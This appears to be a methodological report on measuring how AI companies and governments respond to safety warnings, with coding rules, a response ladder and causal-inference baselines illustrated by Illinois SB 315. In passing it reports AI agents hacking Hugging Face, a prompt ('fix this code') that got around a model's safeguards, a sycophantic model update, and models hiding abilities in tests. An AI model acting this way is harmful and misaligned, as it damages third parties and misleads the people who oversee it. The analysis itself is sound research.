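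How much the delay reduced risk is a separate question from whether it counts as a response. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports results from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run is on hold. The group expects more from another measure that Amodei announced the same day, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. If Anthropic followed that rule for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.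 With the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require, those delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while the forecasters are measuring how much later the danger arrives, so they don't contradict each other. The estimate of two to three days doesn't settle how useful the pause was, because it leaves out whatever the extra security work achieves. If that work stops someone from stealing the company's next model, most of the pause's benefit will have come from preventing the theft.

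Anthropic has also paused in response to incidents, stopping some training for several weeks after two that it reported in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had previously delayed a model without an incident. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled holding back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because the company was unsure the model was safe. An entry for a pause should therefore record separately whether it happened, what prompted it, and how much effect it had. A single label such as "real response" would hide the difference between the November delay and a withdrawal like OpenAI's, which ended the known problem within days.

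### Safety frameworks

For frameworks, the indicator is the difference between two dated versions. Developers publish the current version, usually with a list of changes, and web archives keep the old ones. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason for it. Revisions tend to come months apart, so a one-year response window is fairer here than a 30-day one.

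Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies' AI risk management frameworks should be seen as early versions of a product, to be tried out and improved. He suggested that critics complain less about a lack of rigor and look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. Resolved questions are a good indicator of a response, but the number of revisions is a poor one because a company can revise its framework to drop an obligation.

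Coders should instead compare the two versions clause by clause. A change is tighter if the new text forbids something the old text allowed, or requires something the old text did not. It is looser if the new text allows something the old text forbade, or drops a requirement. It is neutral if the company may do exactly what it could do before. The table applies this test to some changes from 2025 and 2026.

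| Framework | Change | Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No longer tracks persuasion as a dangerous capability | Looser |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Names new areas to study, such as models that hide their abilities in tests | Neutral until a safeguard depends on them |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that its security must stop from stealing a model | Looser |
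| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Extends safety reviews to some large deployments inside the company | Tighter |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops its unconditional promise to hold back models that lack the required safeguards | Looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Commits to regular public reports on the risks from its models | Tighter |

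Coders should list changes separately and let readers weigh them, rather than add them up. Anthropic's February 2026 revision contains one loosening and one tightening, but that doesn't make it neutral, because a report on a danger and a promise to stop are not equally valuable.

People had relied on the promise that Anthropic dropped. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* reported that, under the October 2024 version, if tests showed that a model was close to certain dangerous abilities, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon, the company would delay its release until it could contain the risk. The 2026 text makes a delay depend largely on what rivals are doing. OpenAI's clause about rivals has a similar weakness. If two companies have such a clause, the first to relax its safeguards gives the other permission to follow. Marius Hobbhahn,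 head of the testing firm Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints a company can easily reason its way into cutting safety work short to stay in the race. Tech Trenches had already used the words "a pledge that never has to be kept" to describe another Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same.

A company's actions can move in the opposite direction from its written policy. Anthropic's framework sorts models into safety levels. Models at ASL-2 offer no more reliable help with biological weapons than an internet search does, while a model at ASL-3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge, so it needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time, eight days after narrowing its definition of ASL-3 security. Someone who looked at only one of these changes would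 record either an advance or a retreat, depending on which one they chose. Similarly, in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and during the same months it was holding back Mythos.

For this reason, coders also need to check what a company does when a model reaches a threshold. One such check was under way in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its framework, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. On November 5, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised a report within weeks on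 where the company stood against its own policy, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The useful entries for this case are the date of Cotra's reading, the date of Anthropic's own finding, and the safeguards that followed. Anthropic might agree that it has crossed the threshold and do what the policy requires, or it might disagree and explain why. It might also rewrite the threshold. When a company does this after an outside expert has said it crossed the threshold, coders should mark the new version as looser unless they have strong reason not to. Outsiders will have trouble judging any of this because Anthropic had METR redact much of the report. McCandlish said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

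California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But Anthropic wrote a separate framework for complying with SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The reason may be innocent, since a lawyer would advise any company to keep its aspirations out of a document it can be fined for violating. Coders have to track both documents, because a tighter clause counts for less in the unenforceable one.

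The same caution applies to promises companies make outside their frameworks. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access employees have, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says that in practice neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made the same promise, is giving evaluators the full access promised. Until someone publishes what the evaluators may see, the fair code for this promise is "partly kept".

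### Laws and enforcement

Most government documents about AI are not legally binding. Coders should record four stages separately: when a legislator introduces a bill, when an executive signs a law, when a duty takes effect, and when someone pays a penalty. Legislatures publish the dates of the earlier stages, while penalties appear in court records and announcements by attorneys general.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
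|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, with a rewrite in March 2026 |
| Duties in force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Going by these dates, a state needs one to two years to turn a bill into a legal duty, and that is quick. California had started earlier with SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in September 2024, so its legislators needed about two years from their first attempt. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. A test that gives a legislature only six months to respond would in effect guarantee the finding that it ignored the warning.

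Both laws respond to warnings mainly by requiring disclosure. Mint's reporter noted that no American rule in late 2024 required companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish frameworks, report incidents and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act has much the same content. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety or lets the state block a model, so a developer could publish a weak framework, follow it and break no rule. Mowshowitz has the same worry about any requirement to write risk reports, because he can't see how to specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

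The penalties are also small relative to the size of the companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and California's largest fine is about 0.001% of that. A fine might still hurt a company, because it would give customers and plaintiffs an official finding to cite. But a tester should not count a penalty clause as enforcement, because someone has to bring a case, and in California only the attorney general can.

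Some actions should be given negative values. When President Trump took office in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden requiring developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. By June 2026 the EU had amended parts of the act, though *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) stresses that Europe is still going ahead with it. A count of new laws would miss these changes and make 2025 look like a year of steady progress, even though the US federal government mostly retreated that year.

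The veto of SB 1047 was a disappointment, but its value is zero, not negative, because it left the law as it was. The RAISE Act is harder to code. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The governor signed it on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and the rewrite removed this ban and cut the fines. The result still counts as a positive response, because the right comparison is with the law New York had before, and it had none. The comparison with the original bill belongs in a separate column, where it could help to explain why the response was no stronger.

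Governments can move faster when they use existing powers. Trump's order on AI and network security came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei found the order too weak and asked for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Bracy writes that a "regulatory winter" in 2025 gave way to a spring that began partly with Mythos. Simon MacDougall, a speaker at the conference Bracy was covering, said that the biggest event isn't always the one that drives new regulation, and that timing and public pressure also matter.

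The export controls of June 2026 came even faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and at 5:23 p.m. that Friday the White House imposed controls that made the company switch off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reports that Amazon had told the administration about a way around Fable's safeguards. It says officials called Amodei, who argued that there was no need to shut the model down, and later complained that he had not taken the problem seriously.

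This warning had a date and an addressee, and it drew a forceful, more than symbolic response within days. It is doubtful that the response reduced any risk. According to Mowshowitz, asking Fable to "fix this code" got around the safeguards, and older public models could easily find the same weaknesses it then found. If he is right, the government shut down the best tool for repairing software over an ability that attackers could already get elsewhere. The controls remain the clearest example of enforcement in this period, but they show that how forcefully a government acts is a poor measure of how much safety it gets.

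Agreements between governments and companies belong lower on the scale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is one of several developers that have signed a commitment with Trump to police their own models. A company can leave such an agreement or interpret it loosely, so coders should record it as an acknowledgement and raise the code only if a signatory changes its behavior.

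### Money

The recipient of a warning who takes the risk seriously will normally spend money on it. The indicators are the budgets of public AI safety institutes, foundation grants, and developers' own safety spending. Public budgets come out once a year, so a response may take 12 to 18 months to appear in them. Foundations can make grants within months. A developer can reassign its staff in a week but rarely discloses what that costs.

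| Money | Published figure |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in the spending law for fiscal 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research | About $40 million |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations |
| Anthropic's total safety spending | Not public |
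| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's total safety spending | Not public |

The largest amounts are probably in the rows without a number. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) claims that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI's risks. It gives no figure, and the phrase could mean 10% or 40%. Anthropic must file regular accounts now that it has public shareholders, but accounting rules don't require it to report safety research separately from other research.

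Totals alone can mislead because spending on AI is growing fast. If an institute's budget rises by a fifth while investment in AI doubles, the budget falls by 40% as a share of that investment. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year on data centers and other capital projects, most of it for AI. The British institute's budget of roughly $90 million is about 0.014% of that, and the American center's $10 million is about 0.0015%.

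Those percentages make safety spending look tiny, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the $650 billion buys chips and buildings, while an institute mainly pays people. Two better measures for a developer are the share of its research staff who work on safety and the share of its computing power they receive. Anthropic transferred more than 100 people in November, a figure that would be useful if the company also published how many researchers it has.

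Coders should also record promised resources separately from those delivered. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. If that report is right, a coder who counted the full pledge when it was announced would have greatly overstated OpenAI's response.

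Project Glasswing has a milder version of the same problem. Its $104 million headline figure consists of up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's own model and $4 million in cash. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but a credit costs the company only what it spends on running the model, and partners might not use all the credits. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to open-source security through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits are still useful, since the project's purpose was to find flaws before attackers do. But a tester who compares the project with a foundation's grants should use the $4 million figure and list the credits separately.

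### A ladder of responses

Coders can compare such different actions by placing each on a five-level scale. The lower levels roughly match what the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* asks a company to publish after an incident: what happened, why, what the company has done to put it right, and how it will prevent a repeat.

| Rung | What the record must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
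| 1. Acknowledgement | The addressee accepts in public that the event happened or that the risk exists | OpenAI's first post about the GPT-4o update |
| 2. Investigation | The addressee finds out what happened and why, in enough detail for others to question it | OpenAI's longer post of May 2, 2025 |
| 3. Repair | The addressee changes a product or a practice | The return to the earlier GPT-4o, and the restriction of Mythos Preview |
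| 4. Binding rule | The addressee creates or accepts a duty that nobody can drop at will | SB 53 |
| 5. Enforced limit | An authority stops or punishes somebody | The export controls of June 2026 |

The first two rungs can be only days apart. The programmer Simon Willison criticized OpenAI's first post as "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), he welcomed the second post and compared it to a good engineering report after an outage.

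A response becomes more than symbolic at the third rung. An inquiry that produces a report but changes no practice constrains nobody, however thorough it is, and congressional hearings seldom go further. The database's own examples show how easily a statement can be mistaken for a stronger response. In 2016 a security robot made by Knightscope collided with a 16-month-old boy in a California shopping center. The company apologized in a statement that listed the robots' nearly 30 sensors and the 25,000 miles they had driven without a reported incident. The database counts this as an incident response but notes that it gave few details about prevention. On the ladder it is an acknowledgement with some investigation. Facebook's response to a network of fake accounts with AI-generated faces reaches the third rung because the company removed hundreds of pages and groups, although it also didn't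 explain how it would prevent a recurrence.

Addressees can skip rungs or reach them out of order. Anthropic was already holding Mythos back when it first told the public about the danger, and the White House went straight to an enforced limit. Coders should therefore record when the addressee reached each rung within the response window, not only the highest.

Companies and governments also need separate scores. A developer acting alone will rarely get past the third rung, because it can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Giving it a low mark for this would be unfair, since a company cannot pass laws. A government can, so if it has known about a risk for three years and has only held hearings, its place on the second rung is informative.

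The rungs measure how firmly an addressee has acted, which is a poor guide to how much safer anyone is. The export controls are on the top rung but may have achieved almost nothing, while OpenAI's rollback, two rungs lower, removed a faulty product from use within days. Negative actions need their own entries, with the rung that the addressee came down from. Trump's revocation of the testing order, for instance, removed a binding rule. Anthropic's November delay counts as a repair because the company changed its schedule and moved people to safety work. But Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, so coders should leave the column for the triggering warning empty unless they find better evidence.

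## Estimating what would have happened without the warning

Governments and companies regularly adopt AI rules and safeguards, so some will follow any warning, even one that influenced nobody. To credit an action to a warning, a tester therefore needs to estimate what would have happened without the warning.

Inaction is just as easy to misread if a test looks at only one addressee. On July 16, 2026, the public learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks later Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, was still urging Congress to investigate. A test that looked only at Congress would have found no effect at that point. But AI companies had already announced new joint work on cybersecurity, and the software company JFrog had repaired the flaw that let the agents reach the internet,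 as Fortune (2026) reported. One addressee may even do nothing because another has acted, since a legislator has less reason to write a bill about a problem that a company has just fixed.

### The Illinois law of July 2026

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the same month that the Hugging Face incident became public. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and, for the first time in any American state, pay for an independent audit every year. Anyone who records events by month or by quarter would see the incident and the law together, and could easily conclude that Illinois had heeded the warning.

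The exact dates rule this out. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *IL SB0315*, gives the bill's history, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) gives the history of an earlier bill. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) covers the signing, and Fortune (2026) reported when each company disclosed the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
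| January 24, 2025 | A senator files SB 315, a technical change to a law on predatory loans |
| February 3, 2026 | Senator Mary Edly-Allen files SB 3312, an AI bill with the title that SB 315 later takes |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| May 11, 2026 | Edly-Allen files the first AI amendment to SB 315 |
| May 21, 2026 | The Senate passes SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 |
| May 27, 2026 | The House passes it by 110 votes to 0 |
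| July 6, 2026 | Pritzker signs it |
| July 9–13, 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16, 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 21, 2026 | OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible |

The attack began three days after Pritzker signed the law, so it can't have caused him to sign. He had made the decision well before July 6, since he announced on May 27 that he would sign, according to *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026).

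The official introduction date is misleading too. The Illinois General Assembly's original text, *SB0315* (2025), only made a minor edit to the short title of the Predatory Loan Prevention Act. In May 2026, the Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the enacting clause with the AI act. A coder who relied on the introduction date would think Illinois had worked on this law for 18 months, and might wrongly rule out every warning after January 2025 as an influence on it.

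A third error can come from dating the response by when its duties begin. Parts of the act take effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start only in January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A coder who used the start of the audits as the response date could wrongly credit the response to an incident in 2027.

SB 315 may still be a response to earlier warnings. At the signing, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned an AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a municipal water utility that involved AI systems, and Mythos. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that legislators also modeled the bill on the California and New York laws of 2025. The law therefore belongs in the record as a possible response to those warnings, but not in the entry for the Hugging Face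 incident.

### Baseline 1: the trend before the warning

The simplest baseline projects the addressee's past behavior forward, a method statisticians call interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) demonstrate it in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They used 59 months of hospital records from before and after the ban, and found that admissions for acute coronary events were about 11% lower than expected without it.

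A tester of AI warnings would first choose an outcome to count, such as the number of binding measures per month, and decide how soon a warning ought to affect it. The next step is to fit a trend to the months before the warning and project it forward. The gap between the projection and what actually happened is the estimated effect. In symbols:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

- Yₜ is the outcome in month t.
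- T is the number of months since the record began.
- T₀ is the value of T when the warning arrived.
- Xₜ is 0 before the warning and 1 after it.
- β₀ is the level at the start of the record.
- β₁ is the change per month before the warning, which is the underlying trend.
- β₂ is the sudden jump or drop at the warning.
- β₃ is the change in the slope after the warning.

The baseline is β₀ + β₁T, and the effect of the warning is what the other two terms add. Suppose an institution starts at 2 measures a month, and that rate rises by 0.1 each month. A warning in month 12 produces a jump of 1 and raises the slope by 0.2. By month 15 the baseline is 3.5 and the actual figure is 5.1, so the warning accounts for 1.6 measures that month.

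The tutorial originally gave the last term as β₃TXₜ, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a correction because that version is easy to misread. With that term, β₂ in the invented example would be 1 − (0.2 × 12), or −1.4. Someone who mistook this for the jump would report that the warning had reduced the number of measures.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affected the outcome at the same time. The second assumption fails for July 2026, when Anthropic also reported two incidents of its own. If developers tightened their security in August, the equation could not show how much of the change was due to each company's incidents.

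A short record also makes it hard to estimate what would have happened without the warning. California signed its frontier AI law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. A fourth state law by early 2027 would roughly match that pace, but three laws are too few to establish a trend. Lopez Bernal and colleagues caution that studies with few time points may lack the power to detect an effect. They also discourage choosing the shape of the expected effect after looking at the data, because a tester who tries enough shapes will find one that fits a random fluctuation.

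### Baseline 2: an institution that did not receive the warning

A comparison group can correct for events that affect everyone. The method is called difference-in-differences, and its formula needs only four averages:

DiD = (W₁ − W₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

W₀ and W₁ are the average outcomes of the warned institutions before and after the warning. C₀ and C₁ are the averages for the comparison institutions in the same two periods. The first bracket is the change among the warned institutions, and the second is an estimate of how much they would have changed without the warning.

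*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) reworks the method's best-known application, David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in 1992, while neighboring Pennsylvania left its minimum unchanged. Average staffing at New Jersey's fast-food restaurants rose from 20.44 to 21.03 full-time equivalents, a gain of 0.59. In eastern Pennsylvania it fell from 23.33 to 21.17, a loss of 2.16. The estimated effect is 0.59 − (−2.16), or 2.75 extra workers per restaurant, most of which comes from the decline in Pennsylvania.

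The formula gives the effect of the warning only under three assumptions.

One assumption is parallel trends. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway 2022) explains that the warned group must be one that would have followed the same trend as the comparison group if nobody had warned it. A tester can't observe this, but can check how much the gap between the two groups changed in earlier periods. If the gap between the number of laws two legislatures passed used to change by one a year without any warning, a change of one after a warning is little evidence that the warning had an effect.

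Another assumption is that nobody reacts before the official date. With Mythos, Anthropic reacted two months before the public announcement. A tester who dated the warning to the April announcement would count this response in the "before" period and subtract it from the effect. Early reactions also make trends before the official date hard to interpret. According to *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026), these trends may reflect early reactions, groups that were never comparable, or both.

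The third assumption is that the warning does not reach the comparison group, and global news about AI makes this one very hard to satisfy. Officials in every capital could read about Hugging Face within a day. Mealli and Viviens show that when the comparison group is also affected, the formula measures only a difference between two effects:

DiD = τ₁ − τ₀

Here τ₁ is the total effect on the warned group and τ₀ is the spillover effect on the comparison group. Suppose a warning leads two legislatures to pass three extra laws each, and a tester treats one legislature as unwarned. The estimated effect is zero, although the warning produced six laws. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) describes this bias toward zero as contamination of the control group, and adds that spillovers can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how they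 differ between the groups.

Legislatures also influence each other. Illinois copied much of its law from California and New York, so if a warning in 2024 or 2025 influenced California's law, it indirectly influenced Illinois's too. A tester also should not compare an institution that receives a warning with one that received it earlier, because the earlier one may still be responding. Callaway notes that econometricians sometimes call these "forbidden comparisons".

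Some conclusions are still possible despite contamination, but they require further assumptions. If the news pushed the comparison institution in the same direction as the warned one, the true effect is at least as large as the estimate. If the news affected the comparison institution less strongly, the estimate has the right sign. The second assumption seems reasonable when the warned institution is the company whose own model misbehaved and the comparison is a rival that read about it.

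A tester can also drop the comparison and estimate how much the addressee might have changed without the warning. If the addressee went from two measures to five, and could have added or dropped at most one without the warning, then the warning added between two and four.

Private warnings are better suited to this method than public ones. When Anthropic's safety staff raised concerns about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, rival companies had not received the same message, so their release schedules could serve as a comparison. However, a rival that noticed the delay might have hurried its own release to take advantage. Researchers can also compare two outcomes within one institution. After a hacking incident, for instance, a legislature's bills on AI security should change more than its bills on AI in hiring.

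### Baseline 3: dates with no warning

A placebo test applies the same procedure to dates with no warning. The tester draws random dates from the period before the real warning, counts the responses in an equally long window after each, and ranks the real warning's count among them. If half of the random dates were followed by at least as many responses as the warning, there is no reason to credit the warning for the responses that followed it.

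*Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) runs such a check on a model of British unemployment during COVID-19. With a false starting date before the pandemic, the model estimated an effect close to zero, as it should. The check fails for SB 315 because, with a 60-day window, a warning placed on any date from May 7 to July 6, 2026, would appear to have prompted Pritzker's signature.

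Apart from lacking a warning, placebo dates must resemble the real date. The Illinois Senate passed the AI version of SB 315 ten days after Edly-Allen filed the first amendment, and both chambers faced deadlines in late May. A warning in early May would have preceded a rush of new legislation anyway, so a fair placebo for it is early May of another year. Using a quiet week in August instead would greatly exaggerate the warning's effect.

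*Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (August 2026) measured how large this error can be in a study of whether people search the web more after a chatbot answers them. They do, but about 75% of the apparent increase also showed up around timestamps at which nothing had happened. People tend to consult a chatbot in the middle of a burst of activity, when they would have searched more anyway. Most of the increase disappeared when the comparison was with moments of similar recent activity. Estimates of the effect of AI warnings probably have the same problem, because warnings tend to arrive when developers are releasing models and legislators are already paying attention.

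A bad method can also pass a placebo test when there are few data points, because it will often show no significant effect at the false date. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) therefore recommends setting a narrow range around zero in advance and requiring the estimated effect at the false date to fall inside it.

There may also be too few usable dates. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) points out that researchers can usually justify only a short span of alternative dates. The smallest p-value a ranking can produce is one divided by the number of cases, including the real one. In *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025), six comparison units gave a minimum of 1/7, or about 14%, and adding seven placebo dates lowered it to 1/14, or about 7%. To reach the conventional 5%, a tester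 needs at least 19 placebos. In 2026 it would be hard to find 19 separate windows without a serious AI warning.

### Baseline 4: forecasts from before the warning

A forecast made before the warning can reflect everything people knew then, including pending bills and election dates. The tester finds a question with clear criteria, such as whether a state will sign a certain bill by a certain day, and records the probability that forecasters gave before the warning. The warning can have raised that probability by at most the difference between it and 100%. After Pritzker's announcement on May 27, a sensible forecaster would have put the chance of his signing the bill at well over 90%. Even if the attack on Hugging Face had come a week earlier, it could have raised that chance by only a few percentage points.

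The forecast needs to state a numerical probability. If a commentator had only called a federal AI law "unlikely" before the incident, that could have meant 5% or 40%. If Congress then passed such a law, nobody could say how much the incident had raised its chances.

Forecasts can also understate a warning's effect, because good forecasters already account for the chance that the warning will occur. Suppose a new law has a 20% chance of passing without a major incident and a 60% chance with one, and forecasters put the chance of an incident at 50%. They will forecast (0.5 × 60%) + (0.5 × 20%), or 40%. If an incident then happens, the chance rises from 40% to 60%, which looks like an effect of 20 points when the true effect is 40. To avoid this error, researchers can ask forecasters in advance how likely the law is to pass if no major incident occurs.

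This baseline also assumes that the forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. A tester can check calibration only over many questions.

### How much one count can show

Suppose that governments normally adopt two binding AI measures per quarter, and that they adopt four in the quarter after a large warning. This doesn't show that the warning doubled the rate, because they might have adopted more than two that quarter without it.

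If measures arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their number in a quarter follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k measures is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number per quarter, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). With λ = 2, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three measures add up to about 86%. Four or more therefore occur by chance in about 14% of quarters.

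| Measures in the quarter | Probability if the average stays at 2 | Probability if the warning doubles it to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 2% |
| 1 | 27% | 7% |
| 2 | 27% | 15% |
| 3 | 18% | 20% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% |

A quarter with no measures also has a probability of about 14%, so seeing none after a warning is no more remarkable than seeing four or more. Even if warnings have no effect, the chance that at least one of the eight quarters in a two-year period has four or more measures is about 71%, so a writer who is free to pick the quarter will usually find one that suits the argument.

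A single warning also provides little statistical power. In this example, the tester would have to require at least six measures in the quarter to keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%. If the warning really doubled the rate, the test would detect the effect only 21% of the time. With four such warnings in separate quarters, the tester could add up the counts and require 14 measures in total, which would raise the chance of detecting a doubling to about 73%. But there have been few large AI warnings, and they have come close together, so their effects overlap.

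Real measures are also less regular than the Poisson distribution assumes. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that this is common in count data and makes results look more certain than they are. If governments averaged four measures per quarter in the half of quarters when legislatures are in session, and none in the rest, the overall average would still be two, but about 28% of quarters would have four or more.

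### How far one response should change anyone's mind

A tester can use Bayes' theorem to weigh a single observation. In another invented example, the tester thinks an institution is equally likely to heed warnings or ignore them. If it heeds them, it will take a qualifying action after a given warning with probability 0.7. The baseline is the probability that it will take such an action for other reasons even if it ignores warnings, which is 0.4 here.

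If the tester observes a response, the probability that the institution heeds warnings becomes

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 64%

If there is no response, the calculation uses the probabilities of inaction, 0.3 and 0.6:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 33%

Neither observation is strong evidence. Starting from even odds, it would take six responses in a row to raise the probability above 95%, and that assumes each response is separate evidence. Three states with similar laws are not three separate observations if two of them copied the third.

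The result depends heavily on the baseline, the probability that an institution would act even if it ignored warnings. If the baseline is 0.65, a response raises the tester's estimate that the institution listens only from 50% to 52%. Much of the public argument about whether a law or a pause "proves" that institutions listen is a disagreement about this number, though people seldom state it. By the end of May, SB 315 was almost certain to be signed whether or not institutions listen to warnings, so the signature was almost no evidence either way.

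### Tracing the cause of a single decision

When there are too few cases for statistics, a tester can look for evidence of how one decision was made. Political scientists call this process tracing, and they classify its tests by what passing or failing each one would prove.

Failing a "hoop" test almost rules an explanation out, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a "smoking gun" test nearly proves an explanation, while failing weakens it only slightly, because most true explanations leave no such evidence. The invented figures below express this in Bayesian terms, starting from even odds that the warning caused the action.

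| Test | Chance of passing if the warning caused the action | Chance of passing if it did not | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

The most useful hoop test is chronological, because a cause has to come before its effect. The Hugging Face incident fails this test as an explanation of SB 315, but Mythos passes, since Anthropic announced it on April 7 and the AI amendment followed on May 11.

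Edly-Allen had filed SB 3312 two months before the Mythos announcement, so Mythos can't explain why Illinois had a frontier AI bill, though it might explain a change to the bill. The official synopsis of SB 3312 lists safety frameworks, incident reports and penalties but not audits, which SB 315 requires every year. The claim that Mythos helped bring about the audit requirement therefore passes the hoop test, but the same claim about any other event that spring would also pass.

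An email from April in which a sponsor asked for audits because of Mythos would be very strong evidence that Mythos influenced the bill. Didech's reference to Mythos at the signing is much weaker evidence, because a politician defending a finished bill will mention any recent event that supports it. Edly-Allen made a more general case when presenting the bill in committee on May 13, comparing AI to the "wild, wild West" and, as Schweikert reports, arguing that lawmakers could not repeat the approach they had taken to social media. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats after the signing, Edly-Allen said the aim was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Those reasons suggest that general predictions of danger influenced the sponsor at least as much as any one event did.

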